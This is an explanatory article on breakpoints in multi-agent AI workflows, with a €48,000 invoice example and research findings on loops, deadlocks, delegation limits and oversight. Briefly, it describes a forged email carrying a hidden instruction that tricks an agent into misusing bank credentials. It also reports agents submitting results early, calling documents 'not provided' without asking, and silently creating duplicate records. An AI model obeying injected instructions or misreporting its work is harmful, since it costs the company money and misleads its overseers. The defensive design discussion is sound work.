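# Breakpoints in multi-agent workflows: how chains of AI agents approve, challenge, pause, reverse, escalate, time out and settle conflicts

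## What is a breakpoint, and what must it specify?

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions with tools, such as searching a database, editing a file, sending an email or instructing a bank. Developers often split a larger job among several agents in a workflow, a task divided into steps that different agents or people carry out. An orchestrator, which may be an agent or an ordinary program, assigns the steps and receives the results. A handoff is the transfer of work, with some record of it, from one agent to the next. A breakpoint is a place in a workflow where a stated rule stops, redirects or reverses the work. The rule may apply because an action needs somebody's consent, an agent objects, nobody has answered a question, or a completed action turns out to be wrong.

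The vocabulary has not settled. Anthropic's developer guide, *Building effective agents*, uses "workflow" for systems that follow code paths fixed in advance and "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process. A company can combine the two by fixing the order of the steps and letting each agent decide how to do its own. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* uses "handoff" only when control moves to a specialist agent. In the alternative it describes, a manager agent calls specialists as tools and keeps ownership of the reply. The choice between these two arrangements determines which agent is responsible for the result.

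### The invoice example

Suppose a company pays its suppliers through four agents. An intake agent reads each invoice and creates a record of the supplier's name, the amount, the account number and the due date. A checking agent compares the record with the purchase order and the company's file on the supplier. A payment agent instructs the bank, and a notification agent then writes to the supplier that the money is on its way. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, passes the record between the agents, and a finance manager is responsible for the whole process. An invoice for €48,000 arrives from a supplier the company knows well, whose bank details have just changed. The supplier may have switched banks, or someone who broke into its email may have changed the details.

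A single agent handling the whole invoice could still see the message about the new account when it made the payment. The payment agent has only a record, which the intake agent wrote and the checking agent marked "checked". If the checking agent meant only that the amount matched the purchase order, but the payment agent assumes the account number was checked too, the company sends €48,000 to an account that nobody verified. Each agent has done its own step more or less correctly, and the error is in the handoff between them.

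*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) borrows the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. The paper argues that for current models this zone includes nearly every request that triggers no hard safety rule, so a small misreading of what A wanted can pass all the way down a chain from A to B to C. The paper proposes a framework and doesn't report an experiment, but the invoice example shows how the mechanism could work. *AGENTOPS01-BP02 Design multi-agent handoff procedures with human-in-the-loop escalation*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, approaches the problem as an engineering matter and treats a handoff as a data contract. An agent that receives work without such a contract must either ask again, which takes time, or guess,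 which adds errors.

One remedy is fewer handoffs. OpenAI advises developers to start with a single agent and warns that splitting the work too early creates more places that need approval without necessarily improving the result. When splitting the work is worthwhile, the workflow needs points where something other than the next agent's willingness to continue determines what happens.

### Seven kinds

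The word comes from debugging. On ENIAC, one of the earliest digital computers, programmers set the flow of a program by plugging in cables between units, and they could stop it at a chosen point by removing a cable, which they called a breakpoint. The programmer Betty Holberton came up with the idea. LangGraph, LangChain's library for building agents, keeps this sense in its static breakpoints, which stop a run before or after a given step so that a developer can inspect it. LangChain recommends against using them for human review and offers a separate function, the interrupt, which a developer can place anywhere in the code and make conditional on what the agent is about to do. Breakpoints in a multi-agent workflow resemble the interrupt more than the debugging tool, because they stop the work so that somebody can make a decision.

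Seven kinds cover most of what such a rule can do.

- In an approval, an action waits for consent. The place where it waits is an approval gate, and the reviewer is the person or agent who answers there.
- A challenge is an objection by one agent to another's output or instruction. It amounts to a veto if the work has to stop until someone answers it.
- A pause suspends the work without passing judgment on it. The system saves a checkpoint, a state from which the workflow can resume.
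- A reversal deals with work already done. Rollback returns a system to an earlier saved state, while compensation is a new action that offsets the effect of a completed one, such as asking for money back after the bank has sent it.
- Escalation passes a decision to someone with more authority, skill or information.
- A timeout limits how long the workflow waits for an answer. If it expires in silence, the workflow takes a default action.
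- Conflict resolution decides between agents whose outputs or instructions cannot both stand, as when one agent wants the invoice paid today and another wants it held.

A single incident can run through several of these. The checking agent challenges the new account number, the payment pauses, the request for approval goes to the finance manager, she is on a plane, the timeout expires and the decision passes to somebody else. (One trap in the vocabulary: when Anthropic writes of agents pausing at checkpoints for human feedback, it means the stopping place, whereas in LangGraph a checkpoint is the saved state.)

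Business software had many of these devices well before language models. In the mid-2000s, Russell, van der Aalst and ter Hofstede catalogued in *Workflow Exception Patterns* how commercial systems handled departures from a planned process, such as missed deadlines and broken constraints. In their scheme, handling any exception means deciding what happens to the affected work item, what happens to the other work in the same case, and what action repairs the damage. They also noted that designers can write handlers only for the types of exception they expect.

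Escalation in that literature often meant relaxing the process to save time. In a workflow of AI agents, it more often means taking extra time so that someone better placed can decide, a difference that matters to designers who copy the older methods. In *Deadline-based Escalation in Process-Aware Information Systems*, van der Aalst, Rosemann and Dumas treated escalations as events that an organisation expects regularly and can prepare for. The organisation detects that a case is late or will be, decides on a measure, and carries it out. Their working example is an Australian insurer. In the storm season its weekly calls, normally around 9,000 at each of two call centres, rose above 20,000. The insurer added staff and shortened its list of questions, which cut an experienced call handler's average time per call from 550 seconds to 380.

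### Eight things to state

"Large payments need approval" sounds like a complete rule, but it leaves most of the design open. Before the workflow runs, somebody has to state:

1. what triggers the breakpoint;
2. who holds authority once it has triggered;
3. what stops in the meantime and what carries on;
4. what the reviewer sees;
5. which answers the reviewer can give;
6. how long the workflow waits;
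7. what it does if nobody answers;
8. how the work resumes, and what record remains.

LangGraph is a convenient test of this list because LangChain documents what its software handles and what it leaves to the developer. If a developer only calls the interrupt function, LangGraph saves the state and pauses. It will run the workflow even though this leaves several of the eight entries unspecified.

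The trigger can be a feature of the action, such as its amount or a change of account. It can also be a failed check, an objection, or a sign that work has stalled, either in a loop, where agents repeat steps without making progress, or in a deadlock, where agents wait for each other and none can proceed. AWS asks designers to separate two triggers for escalation. A task outside an agent's abilities should go to another agent, while low confidence, high stakes or running out of retries should bring in a person. A workflow that mixes the two will either send people too many routine cases or handle a serious one automatically. If no trigger is stated, the workflow relies on the agent to judge what is unusual, and the €48,000 payment may not look unusual to the payment agent, because the supplier is familiar, the amount matches an order and the record is marked "checked". A developer can avoid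 relying on that judgement by putting the interrupt inside the payment tool, so that the workflow pauses whenever an agent calls the tool.

Authority is the right to make a given decision or take a given action in the workflow. A payment agent may have credentials that let it send €48,000 at any moment without having the authority to do so. Tomašev and colleagues note that delegating a task includes assigning responsibility and authority as well as dividing up the work. A breakpoint transfers the right to decide, and its rule must name who receives it. LangGraph, for example, resumes a paused run when a program calls it again with the run's identifier and an answer, and the developer has to settle who may make that call. Otherwise the orchestrator, whose job is to get the steps finished, might supply the answer itself. LangChain gives a similar warning to companies whose approvals live in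 a separate system. An answer that restarts the run shows only that the operator came back, so the workflow should look up the actual decision in the other system.

A breakpoint must specify what stops, and the obvious choice, the payment, is too narrow. If the payment agent halts but the notification agent keeps running in parallel, the supplier receives a message that the money is on its way. If the workflow holds only the €48,000 invoice, a second, smaller one from the same supplier can still go through to the same new account. Van der Aalst and colleagues describe the scope of an escalation by which tasks and which cases it affects, and a freeze must specify both. For a doubtful bank account, the freeze should probably cover every payment to that account, while the intake agent can go on reading invoices.

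The reviewer sees only what the designer puts in the request. LangGraph accepts any value that it can store as structured text, even one as brief as "Approve payment of €48,000?" A finance manager who reads that sentence and recognises the supplier has no reason to hesitate. The request must therefore include the change of bank details and the extent of the earlier check. For handoffs between agents, AWS recommends a fixed form covering the task, the completed work, stored material and the reason for the handoff, so that the receiver can reject a malformed one. Requests to human reviewers could use much the same list.

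The form of the answer matters because an agent has to act on it. The choices are usually approve, reject and edit. If the manager can type freely, she might write "fine, once they've confirmed the account". This sets a binding condition, a requirement that forbids an action until somebody meets it, but a program that looks only for consent will treat "fine" as approval. LangGraph lets a developer define the expected answer as a typed form and rejects answers that don't fit, but the form is optional, and without one it accepts any answer unchecked. A typed form for this payment would need a field for conditions, and the payment agent would need a rule that an unmet condition blocks the transfer.

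The time limit is the part of a breakpoint that software most readily leaves unset. A LangGraph interrupt, for example, waits indefinitely by default. That can be reasonable for a draft that nobody needs before next week, but it's a poor choice for an invoice with a due date, or for two agents that are waiting for each other while every individual operation looks healthy. AWS treats any wait beyond a set limit as a suspected deadlock and requires an automatic response, because otherwise the stall lasts until a person notices. It rates the risk of going without such procedures as high, but gives no figures on how often they fail. A workflow can also act before the full wait is over. Van der Aalst and colleagues compare a case's deadline with both its actual and its predicted completion time. Once the actual completion time is past the deadline, the case is late and only remedies are left,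 but a workflow that can predict the completion time may act as soon as the prediction is past the deadline, when there is still time to find another reviewer.

A timeout with no default action only notifies people that they are late. SAP's *Modeled Deadline Monitoring or Standard Escalation*, a help page for the company's business software, describes a "standard escalation" in which named recipients get a notice of the missed deadline. The notice alone does not determine what happens to the invoice. But a default action can also do harm. Van der Aalst and colleagues sketch one design in which a task that misses its deadline may first go ahead with some of its data missing, then a wider group of people may do it, and finally the workflow skips it. They concede that quality demands rule this out in some cases. If the check on the supplier's new account followed this design and nobody responded,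 the workflow would end up paying whoever sent the new details. In another of their examples, which suits the invoice better, a case goes to the superior of a department head who does not react within two weeks. No money moves in the meantime, although two weeks may be too long for the supplier.

A breakpoint must also specify how the workflow resumes, because resuming can repeat an action already taken. LangGraph reruns the interrupted step from the beginning rather than continuing from the line where it stopped. If the payment agent instructs the bank and then asks the manager to confirm within the same step, it will instruct the bank again when she answers. LangChain therefore advises developers to put such actions after the pause or make them idempotent, meaning that repeating them has the same effect as doing them once. After a long wait, the workflow should also reread prices, policies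 and permissions, because circumstances may have changed since the reviewer last checked; for example, the supplier may have written to disown the new account.

The record needs the reviewer's name, the time, the answer and the request exactly as the reviewer saw it, so that a later reader can see what the decision was based on. If the log holds only "approved", an auditor checking the €48,000 payment three months later cannot tell whether the finance manager agreed to the new bank account or only to the amount.

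## What goes wrong in chains of agents, and how can a workflow notice?

A designer has to choose the triggers for breakpoints before the first run, and the best guide is a count of how earlier systems failed. Researchers make these counts from traces, the full logs of what each agent wrote and did during a run. They read a sample of traces, name the kinds of error they find, and use those names to label a larger collection. The counts depend a good deal on which systems the researchers sampled and who labelled the traces.

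### What researchers counted

Most later work builds on the count of failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers worked with expert annotators to analyse 150 traces closely, and identified 14 failure modes in three groups, a scheme called MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy). The annotators' agreement had a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A language model then labelled the larger collection of 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, the software packages developers use to build teams of agents.

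| Group | Share | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the role specification (1.5%) |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 32.3% | acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.8%) |
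| Task verification | 23.5% | verifying wrongly (9.1%), verifying partly or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The shares add up to 100% of the failures, so they don't measure how likely a run is to fail. Repeated steps and not recognising when to stop together account for 28.1% of failures, and a stopping rule outside the agents could catch many of these.

These percentages are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. *Maat* (2026), which proposes fixed checks at handoffs, omits the frequencies of individual failure modes because they changed between revisions of MAST. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes an older split of 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%, based on about 200 traces.

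A larger problem is that the middle group's 32.3% should not be read as the share of failures in which agents misunderstood each other. Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, went back to the public data to find cases in which one agent misjudged what another knew or intended. Of 423 traces with a misalignment label, they set aside 258 runs on maths problems, because the "other agent" there was a program that only executes code. The trouble in those runs lay in the protocol between a solver and its tool, which they confirmed by hand in all eight traces they checked. A wider pass over 242 traces from other frameworks produced 39 clear cases. The true number may well be higher, because a trace counted only if it also contained enough evidence to identify a better action.

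Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, collected 22,848 closed issues (problem reports that users and developers file on GitHub) from 21 projects. A language model and human reviewers filtered out issues unrelated to agents working together, which left 944. The most common category was orchestration and execution, and the most frequent causes were problems with the workflow, tool integration and memory. In one report, a manager agent passed structured data to a recipient that expected plain text.

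An error of that sort is hard to miss, because the software rejects the value and someone reports it. Issue trackers probably contain far fewer failures in which a run ends normally but gives a wrong result. *MAESTRO* (2026), an evaluation suite for multi-agent systems, found that wrong runs often finish without any explicit error signal, and that language models used as judges can attribute the same failure to different causes.

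Successful runs often contain errors too, so an error alone doesn't show that a run will fail. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined debates, in which several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Of 7,300 attempts, 3,543 ended in a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those had run for more than one round. In 94.9% of these 3,211 debates, agents failed to recover from an error or to take up a correction. In 83.4%, the group decided badly, for instance by agreeing too early. But in a sample of 500 successful debates, labelled without knowledge of the outcome, 91.2% also contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. The groups differed in how often agents stuck to a wrong framing of the problem, which happened in 60% of failed debates and 8% of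 successful ones.

A breakpoint that fires on every error would therefore also stop nearly all the good runs. The finding comes from debates, but it suggests a better trigger for chains too, which is an error or objection that is still unresolved when the work is about to move to the next step.

### Work that never arrives

The closest match to the invoice workflow is EntCollabBench, a benchmark introduced in *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It is modelled on a company, with 11 agents in six departments, and has 300 tasks, such as recording an IT incident, updating a personnel case or ruling on a purchase request. Each agent has only the tools its role allows. To get anything done in another department, it must send an agent there a request with whatever that agent will need.

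The best of twelve models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62% of the tasks, compared with 52.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 42.3% for GPT-5.4. Strong models often exceeded 80% when each role was scored separately. On the longer operational tasks, which consist of several consecutive subtasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 78% of the subtasks but only half of the whole tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 42% of the subtasks and 5% of the whole tasks, and many of its runs reached the last stage but failed on an email or a chat message. Three models decided by majority vote whether each agent had passed, using the state of the databases as evidence. All three were also among the models being tested, which is a weakness in the design.

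The traces show agents skipping a required delegation, delegating before the prerequisites were ready, or passing on too little information. For example, a downstream agent might be asked to publish an article without being given the text. The agent that maintained the knowledge base performed worst of the operational roles, but it did considerably better when it started a task than when it came at the end of a chain. An alarm on that agent's failures would often flag the wrong step, because the fault lay one or two steps earlier.

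Another recurring failure would be worse in a payments department. Agents that couldn't find the record they were supposed to update sometimes created a new one. The invoice workflow would then have two files on the same supplier, one with the unverified account number, and every later step would run without an error.

MAST attributes only 0.8% of failures to withheld information, which seems inconsistent with these results. The difference probably comes from the tasks. Much of MAST's data consists of programming and maths problems, in which a team seldom depends on a fact that only one member can look up. In contrast, every EntCollabBench task depends on at least two departments.

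All three sets of percentages probably overstate how often the strongest current models fail on comparable tasks. The main models in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* were GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama, all long superseded. Pitre and colleagues used open models, several of them small. The models Yu and colleagues tested date from spring 2026 or earlier.

The reported kinds of failure have held up better over time than the reported rates. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2,500 runs with recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents acted for different people or organisations and could reach each other only by message. Lead agents routinely submitted their results before the other agents they had asked replied, and did so more often in larger teams. Some listed documents as "not provided"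 without ever contacting the agent that held them. No agent in any run fetched a source again to check another agent's factual claim. The study can help designers choose what should trigger a breakpoint, but it doesn't provide a failure rate for planning, because its scenarios were designed for diagnosis rather than as a benchmark and a chain inside one company has fewer such boundaries.

### Detecting loops

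An agent works in a loop in which the model chooses a tool and the tool's result goes back to the model. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) points out that without an effective limit, this loop can run forever, and every model call costs money. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* cites a catalogue of 63 incidents from production systems that includes runaway loops, exhausted budgets and unlimited retries.

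The simplest guard is a cap on the number of steps. LangChain has one, and OpenAI's software for building agents raises an error when a run exceeds its turn limit. A cap always stops a stuck agent eventually, but it doesn't distinguish a stuck job from a long one. With a cap of 50, an agent that gets stuck at step 4 wastes 46 steps, and a sound job that needs 60 never finishes.

A workflow can catch a stuck agent sooner by fingerprinting its tool calls. After each call, it writes the tool's name and arguments in a standard form, so that differences in spacing don't matter, and computes a short code from them. Identical calls get the same code, and the workflow intervenes when a code appears too often among recent calls. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a version that keeps the last 20 calls and catches a stuck loop within three repetitions. It then offers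 a choice between breaking off and allowing the call once, after which the detector is active again. The developers added the detector after agents kept trying to read a file that didn't exist, a pattern that their step counts were too coarse to catch.

A fingerprint of the call alone produces false alarms. If the payment agent asks the bank every ten minutes whether a transfer has cleared, it has a good reason to repeat the same call. *DeLoop* (2026) therefore counts a step as a loop only if the call, its arguments and the result all match an earlier step. In its example, an agent counting groups of online servers runs the same search three times, gets the same coordinates each time, and never marks the server as visited. This definition would still flag the payment agent if the bank answered "pending" twice, so a deliberate repeated enquiry needs an exemption and its own time limit.

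Fingerprints can also miss a loop. Suppose the intake agent enters the invoice amount with tax, the checking agent sends the record back, the intake agent enters it without tax, and the checking agent sends it back again with a differently worded complaint. No two messages match, but the record alternates between two versions, so the workflow should fingerprint the record as well as the calls. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists such oscillation as a form of looping and adds an alarm for when the agent's state has not changed for a set number of steps.

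But repetition is a weak sign of failure. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) applied MAST's labels to agents diagnosing IT outages. With Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps appeared in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones. Wrong verification was a much stronger sign, appearing in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The great majority of the repeated tool calls were failed calls that the agent retried without correcting. A second identical call after an error message is therefore a better trigger than repetition in general.

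### Progress and budgets

A progress measure tracks what remains to be done, whereas step counts and fingerprints track only activity. Microsoft's Magentic-One, a general-purpose team of agents from 2024, had an early version of a progress measure. After each turn, its orchestrator, itself a language model, answered a fixed set of questions, including whether the team was repeating itself and whether it was making progress. Answers that indicated a problem raised a stall counter, and when the counter passed a limit, the orchestrator drew up a new plan. This method depends on a model correctly detecting that its own team is stuck.

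Jha and colleagues moved this bookkeeping into ordinary code. A controller keeps the list of components still to examine, and the model only judges each one as a cause, a symptom or healthy. By default, the model can evaluate a component at most five times, with at least two other evaluations in between. If the judgement on a component keeps changing, the controller labels it inconclusive and moves on. With these defaults, an investigation of ten components ends after at most 50 evaluations.

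For the invoice, the measure could be the number of open points on the record, such as an unconfirmed account holder, an amount that doesn't match the order, or a missing due date. If that number hasn't fallen after three rounds, the work has stalled, even if the agents are still active. The measure's reliability depends on the rule for closing a point. If an agent can close "account holder unconfirmed" just by writing "confirmed", the number will fall without any progress, so that point should close only when the bank's answer is attached.

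Retries need their own limit because they multiply. Suppose the bank's system is down, the payment tool tries each call three times, the payment agent makes three calls before giving up, and the orchestrator runs the payment agent three times. The bank then receives 27 requests for one invoice, although no part of the workflow exceeded its limit of three. Each invoice should instead have a single limit that counts attempts at every level. It is also useful to limit token use as well as steps, since one step may read a single line and another a long contract. In EntCollabBench, MiMo-V2-Flash repeatedly read the same policy documents without deciding, until its token use grew sharply or it ran out of context, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

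When an alarm goes off, the simplest response is to tell the agent. *RADAgent* (2026), a system that runs analyses of DNA sequencing data with open models, sends a message that forces a summary when the model repeats a tool call. The message ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases, and a cap on calls stopped the other two. That is a small sample from one system, but it makes sense to try a message before imposing a hard limit. A run that reaches the limit should still leave something usable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that the agent explain what it finished, why it could not finish the rest and what would help, and that the system save the state so that somebody can resume the task.

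### Detecting deadlocks

Agents in a deadlock may do nothing, so a counter of steps or calls never moves. Suppose the company tightens two rules after its scare over the new account number. The checking agent can mark a record "checked" only after the bank confirms who holds the account. The payment agent, the only one with access to the bank, can contact it only about records marked "checked". Each rule is sensible on its own, but together they block the invoice permanently because each agent is waiting for the other.

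```
            needs the bank's confirmation of the holder
checking agent ───────────────────────────────► payment agent
      ▲                                               │
      └───────────────────────────────────────────────┘
            needs a record marked "checked"
```

This drawing is a wait-for graph, which database designers have long used. Each arrow runs from a waiting agent to the agent whose action it needs. If the arrows form a cycle, every agent in the cycle is deadlocked unless it has another way to get what it needs. The notification agent would also have an arrow to the payment agent. It is stuck too, but it isn't part of the cycle, so restarting it wouldn't end the deadlock.

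An orchestrator can keep the graph up to date with little effort:

1. An agent that has to wait registers what it needs and from whom.
2. The orchestrator adds the arrow and follows the path onwards from the agent at its tip.
3. If the path comes back to the waiting agent, the orchestrator reports a deadlock at once. If it ends at an agent that is still working, the wait is an ordinary one.
4. When an answer, a refusal or a withdrawal arrives, the orchestrator deletes the arrow.

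Deadlock is harder to detect when an agent can get its answer from more than one source. If the finance manager can also confirm the account holder, the checking agent has two arrows but needs an answer from only one. It is deadlocked only if both arrows lead back to the same group of agents waiting on one another.

Agents can also hide a deadlock by staying active. Shekkizhar and colleagues saw agents repeatedly ask other agents for something they had already been told was unavailable. In some teams, these requests kept circulating and no agent submitted a result. An arrow should therefore stand for an unmet need, whether or not the waiting agent is silent. When an agent is told that something is unavailable, the workflow should delete the arrow and require the agent to try another route or escalate.

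Detecting a deadlock by looking for a cycle of agents waiting on each other requires somebody who can see every wait. Inside one company, that can be the orchestrator. When a buyer's agent deals with a supplier's agent, each side may know only what its own agent is waiting for. Shekkizhar and colleagues report that current systems for messages between agents cannot distinguish a pending request from a deadlock. Their own message hub avoided deadlocks by letting a wait expire with a notice, after which the agent could carry on. When nobody can see every wait, a time limit is the remaining defence. It also covers a reviewer's failure to answer, which creates no cycle to detect.

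To break this deadlock, somebody has to remove an arrow from the graph. Cancelling one task and running it again later, as a database typically does with deadlocked transactions, would not help, because the two rules would produce the same cycle. If the payment agent no longer needs the "checked" mark, the €48,000 can go out unverified. Letting it ask the bank for the account holder's name before the record has the mark would remove the cycle without moving any money. The choice changes a safeguard, so it belongs to whoever has authority over the rules, here the finance manager. She could make it before the first run by drawing the graph from the rules.

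### How many rounds of revision?

Designers deliberately let agents send work back for correction, and they have to decide when this loop ends. Suppose the checking agent returns faulty records to the intake agent, and each round produces an acceptable record with probability 0.6. Three rounds all fail with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so of 1,000 invoices, 64 would reach a person after three rounds. Two more rounds would cut that to about 10, so it seems worth letting the agents try again.

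The multiplication assumes that the rounds are independent, so that a record which has failed twice is as likely to pass as a new one. But the same model, given the same instructions and the same invoice, will often make the same mistake. In an invented but plausible case, three invoices in ten have a layout that the intake agent always misreads, and it gets each of the others right six times in seven. The pass rate in the first round is again 60%, but it falls in later rounds.

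| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rounds: pass rate | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Independent rounds: still failing | 40% | 16% | 6.4% |
| Repeated misreading: pass rate | 60% | 21% | 4% |
| Repeated misreading: still failing | 40% | 31% | 30% |

Now about 302 of the 1,000 invoices reach a person instead of 64, and further rounds would hardly reduce the number. A company can tell which case it is in by calculating each round's pass rate from its logs. If the rate falls steeply after the first round, the later rounds add expense but few more invoices pass.

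The same distinction applies to chains of steps. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how far apart checks can be. If each step has at least a 95% chance of being right when all the earlier ones were right, then the chance that 13 steps in a row are all right is at least 0.95^13, or about 51%. This calculation doesn't require the steps to be independent, because it only concerns what happens after success. A revision loop depends on what happens after failure, and a good record on fresh work gives little information about that.

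The evidence on what happens after failure is mixed. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which earlier errors made models that answer directly more likely to err later, while Qwen3, in a mode that reasons at length before answering, stayed relatively stable even after 100 turns. They also note that asking a model to reconsider can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Pitre and colleagues found that teams built from a single model more often failed to recover than mixed teams, possibly because agents running the same model share blind spots. Enlarging a team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, but access to retrieved documents reduced them from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions.

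Extra rounds also give a bad record more chances to get through. If the checking agent overlooks a particular fault one time in five, and the intake agent never corrects it, the fault passes within three rounds with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 49%. (This treats the oversights as independent. If the checking agent tends to catch or miss the same fault every time, the figure is nearer 20%.)

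A later round is therefore worth running mainly when something has changed since the last one, such as a document the agent hadn't seen, a different model or a specific error message. Some faults can be detected only with information from outside the workflow. Li and colleagues prove that if two runs leave identical internal records and only one has gone wrong, no monitor that reads just those records can judge both correctly. For example, a supplier's genuine change of bank and a forged one can produce the same email, record and log. To tell them apart, somebody has to ring the supplier on a number the company already had.

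## What has to travel with the work when authority passes?

Suppose the checking agent detects that the supplier's bank details have changed and correctly concludes that no one should pay the €48,000 until someone has phoned the supplier. A separate payment agent makes the payments and has only the information in the handoff, so the safety of the company's money depends on how the handoff conveys that conclusion.

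A handoff can move a task, the authority to carry it out, and accountability for the result, either together or separately. Here, the task is to pay the supplier, and authority is the right to instruct the bank. Accountability is the duty to answer for the result, which may mean explaining the payment to an auditor or covering a loss. The payment agent gets a new task with each record, but it has had its authority since the finance manager set up the workflow. She stays accountable for the payments because nobody can sue or dismiss a program.

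Tomašev and colleagues define delegation broadly enough to include all of this, along with a clear statement of roles, limits and intent. They argue that current systems mostly just split up the work. A payment agent could receive a completed AWS handoff form without being told that it must not pay.

### Limits on delegated authority

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) distinguishes six types of delegation. It starts from contract law, where a delegator assigns a duty, a delegate performs it, and an obligee is entitled to the performance. For the invoice, the finance manager is the delegator, the payment agent is the delegate, and the supplier is the obligee.

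| Type | Limit | Example for the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Full | none | may do whatever the finance manager may do at the bank |
| Scoped | only some actions or resources | may pay invoices but not change supplier files |
| Conditional | only while a condition holds | may pay only if the bank has confirmed the account holder |
| Time-limited | only within a set period | may pay until Friday at 18:00 |
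| Depth-limited | at most K onward delegations | with K = 1, may pass its authority to a sub-agent, which can't pass it on |
| Group | only if several people authorise it | may pay once two of three named managers have agreed |

A designer can combine these limits, and probably should, because a payment agent with only a time limit could still empty the account before the limit expires on Friday evening.

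Whatever the type, a sub-agent should never receive more authority than its delegator has, and it usually needs much less. Suppose the payment agent uses a lookup agent to ask the bank who holds the new account, which requires reading only one entry. If the payment agent hands over its own bank credentials, the lookup agent can also send money, and a forged email about the new account may contain a hidden instruction to do so. Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its valid credentials. If the lookup agent could only read that one entry, the same trick would reveal at most the account holder's name.

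When authority passes through several grants, the strictest limit should apply. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a token, a digital pass for a resource, to which each delegator can add restrictions before passing it on. If the finance manager lets the payment agent spend up to €50,000 until Friday, and the payment agent grants its sub-agent €80,000 until Monday, the sub-agent can still spend only €50,000 and only until Friday. The workflow also has to deduct every payment from one shared balance. Otherwise, two sub-agents with a limit of €50,000 each could together spend €100,000 without either exceeding its delegator's limit.

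Ibrahim and Li turn delegation into a check that an authorization engine, the program that grants or refuses access, can run at every request. An agent gets access to a resource only under three conditions:

- some person has the right to that access;
- an unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from that person to the agent;
- the agent has an active session in a part of the organisation that covers the resource.

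They prove that a system built this way never grants an agent access otherwise. If the finance manager withdraws her delegation to the payment agent, the lookup agent also loses its access, unless another valid chain leads to it. In their tests on synthetic data, with up to about 786,000 relations between people, agents and files, the median check took under 7 milliseconds, so speed is little reason to skip the check.

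The proof compares the last agent's access only with the rights of the person at the start of the chain. A sub-agent could therefore open a folder that its own delegator can't, as long as the person could. Ibrahim and Li let the policy designer define which scopes count as narrower, and a company that wants authority to shrink at every step has to add that rule itself.

It also helps to keep requests separate from grants of permission. When the checking agent sends a record marked "checked", it asks the payment agent to do something. If the payment agent treats the mark as permission, the checking agent is in effect authorising payments, a right that nobody gave it. Ibrahim and Li describe a similar case in software development, where a planning agent lets one agent read design documents and another change the code. A malicious instruction in a document can mislead the reading agent, but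 that agent has no right to change code, so the instruction achieves nothing by itself. The protection would fail if the planning agent also believed the document and granted that right.

### Losing sight of the third agent

Accountability can be lost along a chain of agents even when authority narrows properly at each step. Tomašev and colleagues consider a chain in which A delegates to B, and B delegates part of the work to C. Suppose A is the company's payment agent, B is an outside service that verifies bank accounts, and C is an agent that B hires in the country of the new bank. The company has a contract with B but not with C. B may not want to reveal whom it hires, and it may have agreed to monitor C much more loosely than A would accept. When A receives the answer "account confirmed", C may have confirmed only that the account exists, and A has no way to find out.

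Tomašev and colleagues propose attestation as the remedy. B checks C's work, signs a statement about it and sends the statement to A with its own result. A then verifies B's own work and whether B properly checked C's. Claims for damages also go from A's company to B and from B to C, and B can't excuse itself by blaming its subcontractor. All of this depends on B's competence as a checker, so they want an independent body to certify it. Their sample attestation lists a completed sub-task, a quality score of 0.87 and the computing time used. For the invoice, such a score is useless unless A also learns which name C compared with which document.

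For longer chains they suggest "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human for renewed authority. Accepting liability means something only if a person or company is answerable for the agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every agent carry an identifier for its owner, proof of ownership, a delegation certificate and the period for which the delegation is valid. An auditor could then trace a payment to a responsible person even if the agent that made it no longer exists.

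Recording only a person's name can be unfair to that person, though. Tomašev and colleagues warn against the "moral crumple zone", in which an organisation puts someone into the chain only to absorb the blame. If the finance manager sees only "checked" and can't stop a payment, naming her in the record does more to shield the company's other managers from blame than to protect its money.

### How a condition loses its force

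The checking agent's conclusion about the new account is a binding condition. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested whether such conditions survive a handoff. They wrote office tasks in which one condition was still unmet, such as exporting customer data or sharing a restricted document without the necessary approval. Each run, or episode, had three stages:

1. A reviewer with the full file identified the unmet condition.
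2. A second model call wrote the handoff, in one of several styles that the researchers prescribed.
3. An executor read the handoff and chose an action. It saw the goal and the possible actions, but neither the full policy nor the state of the approvals.

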